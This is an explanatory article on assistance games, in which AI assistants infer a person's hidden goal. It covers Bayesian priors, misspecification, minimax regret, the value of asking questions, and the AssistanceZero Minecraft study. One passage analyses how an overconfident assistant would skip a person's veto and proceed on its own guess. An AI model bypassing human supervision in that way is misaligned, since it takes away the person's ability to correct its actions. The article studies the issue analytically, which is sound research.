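# Assisting people when the prior over their goals may be badly wrong

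## The problem of helping someone whose goal must be guessed

Research on assistance, a branch of artificial intelligence that takes most of its tools from decision theory, studies machines that act for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. The machine may be a robot arm carrying coffee across a desk, a file browser offering shortcuts to folders, or a language model answering a one-line request. Instructions nearly always leave something out, so the machine has to guess. The standard method is to assign probabilities to the things the person might want, revise them as the person acts or speaks, and then do whatever looks best on average. This works well if the starting probabilities are roughly right. If they are badly wrong, an assistant that relies on them can confidently do a lot of damage. Guarding against that possibility means giving up some of the help the assistant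 could have offered.

A few terms recur. The person has the goal, and the assistant acts on the person's behalf without hearing the goal outright. A goal is whatever settles how good each outcome is for the person: the folder someone is looking for, say, or a trade-off between speed and the risk of spilled coffee. The goal prior is the set of probabilities that the assistant gives to the possible goals before it has observed anything. The behaviour model is the assistant's assumption about how likely each action or message of the person is under each goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the revised probabilities:

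posterior(goal) ∝ prior(goal) × probability of what the person did, given that goal

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; after multiplying, the assistant rescales the numbers so that they sum to one.

### The assistance game

Two papers supplied the mathematical model that most of this work uses. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described a "hidden-goal Markov decision process". A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. In the hidden-goal kind, the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. The paper's test cases were modest and included a desktop program that guesses which folder the user is heading for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a more general version. Both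 models are now usually called "assistance games". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the term that way and credits the two earlier papers with the idea.

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩, where

- S is the set of states of the world, which both players observe;
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s;
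- Θ is the set of possible goals, and θ is the person's actual goal, which only the person observes;
- R(s, a₁, a₂; θ) is the reward, the same for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the initial state and the goal, and so contains the goal prior;
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Chance picks an initial state and a goal from P₀. At every step both players see the state, act, collect the same reward and see what the other did. Both try to maximize the expected discounted sum of these rewards, so their interests never conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the employer-employee problem in economics, where the employee has private wishes. In an assistance game, all the difficulty comes from what the assistant does not know.

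Fern and colleagues (2014) treat the person as part of the environment, following a fixed rule of behaviour that the assistant can learn by watching. They suggest initially assuming that people are close to rational, so that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for the goal. In the 2016 game, the person is also a player and may choose an action partly to teach the assistant.

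A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how a robot can combine a goal prior with a behaviour model. A person needs office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The goal prior is uniform over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one. Suppose that under the behaviour model the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

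Regret measures how much less the assistant achieved than the best choice made with knowledge of the goal. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with an "oracle" assistant that knows the goal. In the office case, 90 staples are better than the mixed batch whenever θ is below 4/9, so the oracle would also make staples for every θ the posterior still allows, and the robot's regret is zero.

That result depends on the prior being correct, which the formal game guarantees because chance draws the goal from P₀ itself and both players know P₀. A real assistant has to get its prior from somewhere. Fern and colleagues propose counting which goals people turned out to have in earlier episodes, which takes time and a stable group of users. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They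 drew the goals from a dataset of houses.

Language-model assistants have an even weaker basis for guessing a person's goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the game for conversations, where the goal is an intent written in ordinary language. A language model proposes a small set of candidate intents and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far, partly because a trustworthy prior and a robust behaviour model may not be available. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses no prior. In its repeated version of the game, nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, and regret is measured against the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight.

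### Three ways of being wrong about the person

A prior, goal set or behaviour model is misspecified when it does not match the real person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a wrong model of what people might want from a wrong model of how they behave, and warns that either can leave a robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be. Errors about what people might want are of two kinds, because evidence can raise a goal's probability if it starts small but not if it starts at zero.

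When the prior gives the true goal too little weight, evidence can correct the error, and in a favourable setting it does so quickly. Fern and colleagues analyse an assistant that offers one suggestion per step, which the person accepts if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores without penalty. The assistant always makes the suggestion that suits the goals with the most combined prior weight, counting only goals still consistent with what it has seen. Each rejection removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true goal started with weight p, the person rejects at most log₂(1/p) suggestions in an episode, so at most nine for a goal with a prior of one in a thousand. A wrong prior raises the bound on regret, averaged over goals, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

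The repair depends on the suggestions being harmless and on the person's reactions distinguishing the goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a case where the reactions reveal too little. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two, and the target is one of two shapes. Under the person's true goal, the only good next move is a block at the side. Under the other goal, a side block and a top block are equally good. A perfectly rational person is therefore twice as likely to place a side block under the true goal as under the other, and that is the strongest evidence the move can give the robot. If the robot first gives the true goal probability b, a side block raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is under one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot adds a top block and finishes the wrong shape. If the person starts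 with a top block instead, the robot adds a side block and finishes the same wrong shape, so nothing the person does can prevent the mistake.

The trap depends on the behaviour model's assumption that the person moves as if working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate signals escapes it.

The problem is harder when the prior gives the true goal zero probability, because Bayes' rule then keeps it at zero no matter how much evidence the person provides. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that can represent distance to the table but not distance to the person. When the person pushes the arm away to keep it at a distance, the push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot infers that it should move closer to the table. It compares its hypotheses with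 one another but never tests whether any of them fits the evidence. More experience does not reliably correct the error. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an order-following robot whose model omits something the person cares about will keep taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

Most methods are vulnerable to this problem. Fern and colleagues' method needs the list of goals in advance, and they say it is unclear how one would learn the list from observation. If a language model proposes the candidate goals, any goal it never proposes also gets no weight.

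An assistant whose prior includes the right goals, with sensible weights, can still misread behaviour. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts in a flashy, expensive package. The shopper was in effect unable to evaluate the cheaper package, but the robot assumes they chose freely between the two and infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In extreme cases, a mistake about the available options moves the posterior towards the opposite of the true preference. Inattention has a similar effect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a user who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. If the robot's behaviour model assumes the user attends equally to everything, the robot treats this carelessness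 as evidence of what the user wants.

How much a slightly wrong behaviour model matters is partly an open question. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied it for a method that picks the single goal under which the observed behaviour is most probable. They prove that, when actions are continuous, for any set of observations there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true goal is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since it perturbs behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model. Roughly, the condition is that liking chocolate more never makes someone switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments,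 but a simple navigation task violated it.

A wrong posterior may still do little harm, because the damage depends on the payoffs as well as on the beliefs. In the office supplies example, the person might in fact make one item of each kind only when θ is exactly one half, and so make two staples when θ is 0.45. The robot, still using the old behaviour model, rules out every value from 1/3 upwards, including the true one, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 49.5, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50.

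### A choice between two plans

In the next case the payoffs are less forgiving. Someone asks an assistant to "sort out the spare room" and leaves for the day. Under goal A the person wants the room empty for a lodger. Under goal B they want a workshop. Full plan A sends the tools and timber to the dump; full plan B bolts a workbench to the wall. Modest help means cleaning the room and boxing up what is in it, which is useful either way and finishes neither job. The assistant acts once, cannot ask, and gets no second try. Its prior is 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The payoffs, in whatever units the person cares about, are these:

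| Action | Goal A (prior 0.9) | Goal B (prior 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan A | 10 | −20 |
| Full plan B | −20 | 10 |
| Modest help | 6 | 6 |

The best achievable payoff is 10 under either goal. Subtracting each entry from 10 gives the regret:

| Action | Regret if the goal is A | Regret if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan A | 0 | 30 |
| Full plan B | 30 | 0 |
| Modest help | 4 | 4 |

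The regret table doesn't depend on the prior, so it would be the same for an assistant that was nearly sure of B. Whether the 0.9 should influence the choice depends on how the assistant got it, which can't be determined from the number alone. If A was the goal in 900 of 1,000 similar requests, the remaining 0.1 is an observed frequency that the assistant can use in planning. If the 0.9 is a language model's impression of a short message, the real chance of B might be a half, or the person might want something the table doesn't include.

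Modest help scores 4 points lower than full plan A if the goal is A, and 26 points higher if it is B. The assistant must decide how much to give up in the case it expects to limit the loss in the case it does not.

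## Trusting the prior: the case for the Bayesian assistant

A Bayesian assistant picks the action with the highest expected value under its posterior. In the spare-room case it has seen nothing beyond the request, so it works from the prior alone:

- full plan A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- full plan B: 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −17
- modest help: 6 under either goal

So it empties the room. If p is the probability of goal A, full plan A is worth 30p − 20, which is more than 6 when p is above 26/30, or about 0.867.

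Defenders of this approach point out that the assistant has to act, and that the probabilities are relevant to what it should do. Suppose nine in ten of these requests really do come from people expecting a lodger. Over a thousand requests, full plan A then provides a net 7,000 units of help, and modest help provides 6,000. Choosing modest help therefore gives up 1,000 units to avoid a loss already counted in full in the 7,000.

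Acting on the highest expected value also differs from choosing plans at random to match the odds. Here, that would mean choosing full plan A nine times in ten and full plan B once in ten, which averages 4.6, less than modest help provides. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) made a similar comparison with an assistant that infers which coloured gem a person is after. Acting on expected value was more accurate and took fewer steps than mixing actions across the goals. In the one failure, the inference favoured the wrong gem, and the expected-value assistant confidently carried out the wrong actions, while the mixing assistant sometimes got it right.

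### Planning over beliefs

A single sum is enough when the assistant acts once. Over many steps, what the assistant does now affects what it will know later, and the person also makes choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this two-player game reduces to a problem for one decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world, so it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

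The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players see, but not the goal. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a rule for the person, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Since the goal is the only private information, at least one optimal pair of strategies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's posterior over the goal, so the assistant can forget everything else it has seen.

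For a person who follows a fixed behaviour model, the value of being in state s with posterior b is

V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ expected reward of a + γ × expected V(s′, b′) ]

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the posterior after the person's next action. Because of the last term, the designer needs no separate rule for curiosity or caution. An action that makes b′ more informative gets credit for every later decision that improves as a result. An action that closes off options loses value in each future where the person turns out to want them.

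Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot and a person preparing a meal. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). Each player can prepare one unit per step, and they score only if they make the right meal. The robot can prepare meat first, then whichever of bread or tomatoes the person prepared. Both recipes need one unit of meat, so the robot does useful work while it finds out which meal to make. In larger versions of the game, the computed solutions had the person take actions that were worse in themselves but signalled the goal more clearly, and the pair scored higher because the robot understood the signals.

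Finding the best plan is computationally hard because the coordinator's rule for the person must specify an action for each goal, so the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With four possible actions for each player, there are 64 combinations per step for two recipes and over four million for ten. Malik and colleagues cut this to the robot's four actions by directly computing the person's best reply to each robot plan. Their method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, if the assistant knows how the probability of each action depends on its value. Even so, Fern and colleagues proved that planning exactly for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Practical assistants therefore approximate, often by planning only one question ahead.

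### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant in the spare-room case may now send one message, and the person will answer it truthfully. With the answer it can earn 10 under either goal. Without it, the best it can expect is 7. The question is worth 3, so the assistant should ask if the interruption costs less than 3. The same subtraction at other priors gives:

| Prior on goal A | Best action without asking | Expected payoff | Value of the question |
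|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Modest help | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | Modest help | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Full plan A | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | Full plan A | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | Full plan A | 9.97 | 0.03 |

An overconfident prior therefore stops the assistant from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose the true frequency of goal A is 0.9, the assistant's prior is 0.99, and asking reduces the payoff by 1. The assistant doesn't ask and averages 7, whereas asking would have yielded 9. If the true frequency is 0.5, it averages −5.

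Unreliable answers make this worse. Suppose the person's reply is right only 80% of the time. At a prior of 0.9, a reply of "B" lowers the probability of A to 0.69, so the assistant switches to modest help, and the question is worth 1.36. At a prior of 0.99, the same reply lowers it only to 0.96. The assistant would then go ahead with full plan A whatever the person said, so it calculates that the question is worth nothing.

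Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the classic result that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer never lowers expected value if the assistant can ignore it. Each action's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best available value follows the upper edge of those lines, which bends upwards. The possible answers would move the belief to different points that average to the current belief, and on an upward-bending curve this spread cannot lower the average value. The proof assumes that answers arrive with the frequencies the assistant predicts, so a badly misspecified assistant has no such guarantee in practice.

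Their language-model assistant, REVOIR, applies the rule directly. It imagines the answers to several candidate questions, estimates how much each would improve its response, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, they compared REVOIR with a variant that asked whatever most reduced its uncertainty. With a small language model, the variant asked up to nine questions per conversation, while REVOIR reached slightly better answers with fewer than six. Much of what an assistant can learn about a person is irrelevant to the task. For example, knowing whether the workshop would be for wood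 or metal doesn't help it decide whether to build one.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, since a correction provides information too. But it estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability it assigns to the most likely interpretation. If that probability is too high, REVOIR would underestimate both the chance of a correction and the value of asking a question.

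The same calculation can favour waiting. If the person will be home at six and can explain then, the assistant can get the answer by accepting a delay. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses games in which the assistant learns the true goal only at some later time. The best strategy balances expected reward against staying able to serve whichever of the possible goals turns out to be the real one. In the spare room, that favours packing the tools into boxes and leaving them there until six.

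The assistant can also propose a plan and let the person veto it. Suppose a veto leaves the room as it was, which is worth 0, and the person misjudges one proposal in ten. At a prior of 0.9, proposing full plan A is worth 7.9, more than the 7 from going ahead. At 0.99, proposing is worth 8.9 and going ahead 9.7, so the assistant bypasses the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved a general result of this kind. If the person is fully rational, the assistant always remains under supervision. If the person is only rational within limits, it does so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. Defenders of the Bayesian approach see this as an argument for keeping probabilities, while critics see it as showing how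 much depends on getting them right.

### Admissibility and convergence

In the 1940s Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, largely ruled out doing better with a rule that isn't stated in terms of a prior. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every goal and better under some goal. By Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible rule either maximizes expected value for some prior or is a limit of rules that do.

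The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many goals, lets the assistant randomize, and requires the set of achievable payoffs to be closed and bounded. With two goals, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs under goal A and goal B. Randomizing between rules adds the line segments joining their points, so the set is convex. An admissible rule lies on the upper-right edge, where some straight line touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line determines the relative weights of the two goals, which form a prior when scaled to sum to one. With infinitely many goals, the proof also needs continuity and compactness conditions, and an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayesian rules.

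In the spare-room case, modest help is the best choice for any prior on A between 4/30 and 26/30. Tossing a coin between the two full plans earns −5 on average under either goal. Modest help does better under both, so no prior supports the coin toss. Bayesians conclude that a sensible assistant behaves as if it had a prior anyway, and that it is better to state the prior openly, where someone can check it. This is a good argument for choosing actions by a prior, but it gives little support to the particular number 0.9, because an assistant that chooses modest help out of caution is admissible too. The theorem also takes the list of goals and the behaviour model as given, and if those are wrong, the expected payoffs it compares are wrong too.

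A second argument for trusting the prior is that evidence reduces the effect of a wrong one. Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. Suppose the spare-room assistant could watch the person for a while, and each observation was four times as likely under goal B as under goal A. If it started with a probability of 0.9 on A, it would switch from full plan A to modest help after one observation and to full plan B after three. If it started with 0.99, it would make those switches after two and five observations. Starting with a probability for B that is ten times too low therefore delays each switch by only one or two observations.

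In general, with a finite list of goals, the posterior converges on the true one if three conditions hold: its prior probability was above zero, the behaviour model is right, and the person's actions keep distinguishing it from the others. The evidence also has to arrive before any irreversible action, such as taking the timber to the dump. If gathering evidence takes time or other resources, an overconfident assistant may never gather any.

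In an assistance game, the person may be learning about the assistant while the assistant learns about them. Each player then has to predict someone whose behaviour depends on that prediction. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to how the other player actually behaves. This condition is hard to meet because a player who can predict every strategy on some list will often follow one that is not on it.

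One convergence proof for assistance games avoids the problem by using an idealized computer, but it also assumes that the assistant's prior includes the true goal and that the person comes to act almost optimally. The person must also be able to teach, meaning that whenever the assistant keeps misjudging how good some strategy is, the person can correct it and does worse by not doing so. This is a strong assumption because it requires enough time for the person to teach, for the assistant to change, and for both to benefit. Even then, the proof shows only that each player ends up with a nearly best reply to the other, and the two might still do much better by changing their strategies together.

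### AssistanceZero

For years, a practical objection to all of this was that nobody could do the planning outside toy problems. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In that game, the person and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly scores +1, and doing so incorrectly scores −1.

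The goals come from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that study participants made when asked to build any house they liked. The researchers shrank some houses to fit and kept separate sets for training and testing. They trained a neural network on the training houses to predict, from what had happened so far, how likely each type of block was at each position, which avoided having to write down 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities.

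They recorded 18 building sessions by five people for the behaviour model, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. They then compared eight simulated builders. Two had learned only to score well, and these predicted people's actions badly. Both finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these two did worst. The researchers chose a simulated builder that combined imitation of the recordings with planning, and it finished 44% in five minutes.

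The AssistanceZero algorithm extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves, which requires knowing the score and the next position. In the Minecraft game, both depend on the person's hidden goal, so AssistanceZero uses a network to predict the goal and the person's next action. Its search then averages the reward over the predicted goals.

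The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from trial and error without looking ahead. Early in training most of its placements were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful tuning it built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero in the same test. They also trained two assistants by imitation, along the lines of commercial ones. One predicted a builder's next actions, as code-completion tools do, and the other had additional training on recordings of the human helper. With the chosen simulated builder and unseen houses, the results were:

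| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Then 16 people each built the same house five times: once for practice, once alone, and once each with the imitation-trained helper, AssistanceZero and a human expert. The order varied, and none of them knew which assistant they had. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained helper 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone outlined a foundation, AssistanceZero dug out the rest. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the excess.

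This is strong evidence that planning over beliefs is feasible at scale, and that a prior learned from data can make an assistant much more useful. A uniform prior over all arrangements of blocks would have been useless, since seeing one wall go up would reveal nothing about the next. But the study hardly tests what happens when the prior is wrong. Although the test houses were new, they came from the same collection as the training houses, and the participants built what the researchers assigned them, so no one was trying to build something else, such as a bridge. Mistakes were also easy to undo, because anyone can break a misplaced block.

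During training, the network tended to fit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently, which amounts to a skewed prior, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the error ranges overlap.

### Estimating the prior from other people

The oldest complaint against Bayesian methods is that the prior is arbitrary. Two designers could choose different priors for the spare room, and neither could show that the other was wrong. This may not matter much in small problems. Fern and colleagues have a version of their assistant that uses no prior, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. That logarithm is about ten for a thousand folders, but for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals it is over 1,300, several times the number of actions it takes to build one of the Minecraft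 houses.

Bayesians reply that, for large problems, the prior can be estimated from records of what earlier users turned out to want. If 900 of 1,000 users wanted the spare room, the estimate is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.01. That is safely above 0.867, the point at which full plan A becomes the better choice. A designer who preferred a different prior would need a reason to discount the records.

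The estimate assumes that a new user is like a random draw from the people in the records, so it can be badly wrong for an unusual one. Suppose one person in twenty is a keen woodworker, and only a fifth of the woodworkers want the room empty. Full plan A still averages 7 over everybody, so the assistant's overall record looks fine. For woodworkers, however, it averages −14, while modest help would average 6. Giving them modest help instead would raise the overall average to 8, but the assistant can do this only if the records show who the woodworkers are and include enough of them for a reliable estimate.

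A returning user's own requests are evidence of what they want, but how quickly the assistant should adapt to them depends on how much people differ from one another. If the assistant treats its 1,000 records as if they were all about this user, it will keep choosing full plan A until the user has asked for a workshop 39 times in a row. If it gives the records the weight of ten past requests, one request for a workshop is enough to move it to modest help. The right weight should also be estimated from data, but that requires people who have come back several times, not 1,000 people with one request each. Whatever the weight, a first-time user with unusual tastes gets the population's prior.

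## Guarding against the worst goal: the case for minimax regret

An assistant that can't rely on its prior, perhaps because the person is an unusual newcomer, could look for an action that turns out tolerably well whatever the person wants.

Decision theorists have two main rules for doing this. Maximin payoff, which comes from Abraham Wald, picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951, as Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, recounts, although Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that he did not endorse it. The two rules can disagree sharply:

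| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Lowest payoff | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

Maximin picks Y, giving up a possible 100 to guarantee 1. Minimax regret picks X, because X can fall short of the better choice by at most 1.

Maximin also has trouble when the person might have a goal that nothing the assistant does can serve. Every action then has the same worst-case payoff, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prefer regret for this reason. If no action can serve a goal, the best action does no better than the others, so every action has zero regret under that goal and it doesn't affect the choice.

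In the spare room case, modest help is the best choice under both rules. Its lowest payoff is 6, compared with −20 for each full plan, and its largest regret is 4, compared with 30. Modest help averages 1 unit less per request than full plan A if the prior of 0.9 is right, but it yields 26 more if the goal is B.

### The prior behind a cautious choice

Although minimax regret uses no prior, it often leads to the same choice as some particular prior would. To see why, imagine that an opponent picks the probability p of goal A so as to make the assistant's expected regret as large as possible. The assistant picks an action to make it small, and neither sees the other's move. The expected regrets are:

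- full plan A: 30 × (1 − p)
- full plan B: 30 × p
- modest help: 4

As before, modest help is a best reply for any p from 4/30 to 26/30, with an expected regret of 4. Outside that range, one of the full plans has lower expected regret. Every p in the range is therefore a least favourable prior, meaning one that maximises the assistant's expected regret even after its best reply. An assistant that follows minimax regret here acts like a Bayesian who is unsure which of the two goals the person has.

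The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that this works in general for a finite table of actions and goals, provided that the assistant may randomize:

min over strategies of the largest regret = max over priors of the smallest expected regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to decisions over many steps, with a finite set of possible environments, a fixed number of steps and a known reward function. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so expected regret is linear in the mixing weights. It is also linear in the prior, and this is enough for the theorem to hold. Their model is uncertain about how the environment responds, but the same argument covers a finite list of goals.

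Randomizing slightly lowers the maximum expected regret in the example with X and Y. An assistant that chooses X with probability 0.99 and Y otherwise has an expected regret of 0.99 in either state, while one that always chooses X risks a regret of 1. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call a strategy with the same expected loss in every case an equalizer rule. The least favourable prior here puts 0.99 on state 1, and against it X and Y do equally well. A Bayesian with that prior could therefore choose Y and risk a regret of 99. So not every best reply to the least favourable prior minimizes the maximum regret.

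A designer who uses a uniform prior to skip the calculation may not get the least favourable prior. Even odds are least favourable in the spare room example, but far from it in the example with X and Y, where a Bayesian with even odds would choose X. Grünwald and Dawid show that the most spread-out distribution, in the sense of maximum entropy, is the robust choice when the loss is logarithmic, as it is in data compression. Other losses each need their own version of entropy.

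The opponent must also commit to its prior without seeing what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some repeated assistance games, an opponent that adapts each new goal to the history of play can make any learner's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the person has only two actions to signal with, the loss can be at least one sixth of a unit per round.

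### Partial trust in a prior

Minimax regret does not use the fact that 900 of 1,000 past users wanted the room empty. An assistant can use such records without treating 0.9 as the exact probability by considering a set of priors and choosing the action whose highest expected loss across the set is smallest. Statisticians call this rule robust Bayes or Gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter that stands for the set. The rule is ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains a single prior and fully worst-case when it contains every prior.

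The best-known defence of choosing this way is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal publication 1989). It starts from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single set of probabilities explains this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half for each colour in both urns, which should make the urns equally attractive.

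Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when that person maximizes the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Most of the axioms are standard, such as the requirement that the preferences rank all the options consistently. Two are distinctive:

- Certainty-independence: if someone prefers one option to another, the preference survives mixing both with the same sure outcome.
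- Uncertainty aversion: if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

The second axiom allows for hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name has an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains. The standard independence axiom is stronger than certainty-independence because it applies to mixtures with any option, and it rules out a preference for hedges like this one.

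The theorem shows that caution about priors can be coherent, but it doesn't determine which priors belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler also stress that their rule concerns payoffs and differs from Savage's regret rule. In the spare room, this difference doesn't matter because the best attainable payoff is 10 under either goal. Whether it uses payoffs or regret, the assistant should carry out full plan A only if every prior in the set gives goal A a probability above about 0.867.

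Suppose the designer uses the usual 95% confidence interval as the set of priors. If 900 of 1,000 users wanted the room empty, the interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92, and the assistant chooses full plan A. If 90 of 100 did, it runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, and the assistant chooses modest help. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter standard, on which one option is objectively better than another only if every prior in the set favours it. With 100 records, full plan A and modest help are both objectively better than full plan B, but neither is objectively better than the other. The assistant then uses the worst-case rule to choose between them, and picks modest help.

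A narrow interval is no protection if the records describe the wrong people. Statisticians handle this with contamination: they give weight 1 − ε to the stated prior and weight ε to some other prior that could be anything. In the worst case, the other prior puts everything on goal B, and full plan A is worth

(1 − ε) × 7 + ε × (−20) = 7 − 27ε

This falls below 6 when ε is more than 1/27, or about 3.7%. So if one user in twenty comes from a group missing from the records, a designer who plans for the worst case in that group should choose modest help.

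With a prior of 0.99 on A, ε must reach about 12% to change the choice. Even if the prior puts all its weight on A, an ε above 2/15, or about 13%, is enough. A more confident prior can therefore offset only a limited amount of doubt about whether the prior applies. ε is also a judgement, but the designer can base it on different evidence, such as how often earlier priors failed when new groups of users arrived.

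### Asking the questions that matter

Minimax regret can also decide when an assistant should ask. In the spare room example, a truthful answer reduces the largest regret from 4 to 0, so the assistant asks whenever the harm from interrupting is less than 4, however confident anyone is about the goal. This avoids the overconfident Bayesian assistant's mistake of never asking. But if 999 in 1,000 people really do want the room empty, the answer is worth only 0.03 on average, and the assistant will needlessly annoy nearly everybody.

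Regan and Boutilier develop this idea for Markov decision processes in which the designer knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. They describe a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If r is the list of rewards, the value of the policy is r · f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The rule then has three steps:

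- regret of f under r: max over policies g of (r · g − r · f)
- largest regret of f: the maximum of this over all rewards r within the bounds
- minimax regret: the minimum of the largest regret over all policies f

If the minimax regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward within the bounds. To compute the chosen policy, their program first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions and rival policies. It then searches for the reward and rival that make this policy look worst, adds them to the list, and repeats until it finds nothing worse.

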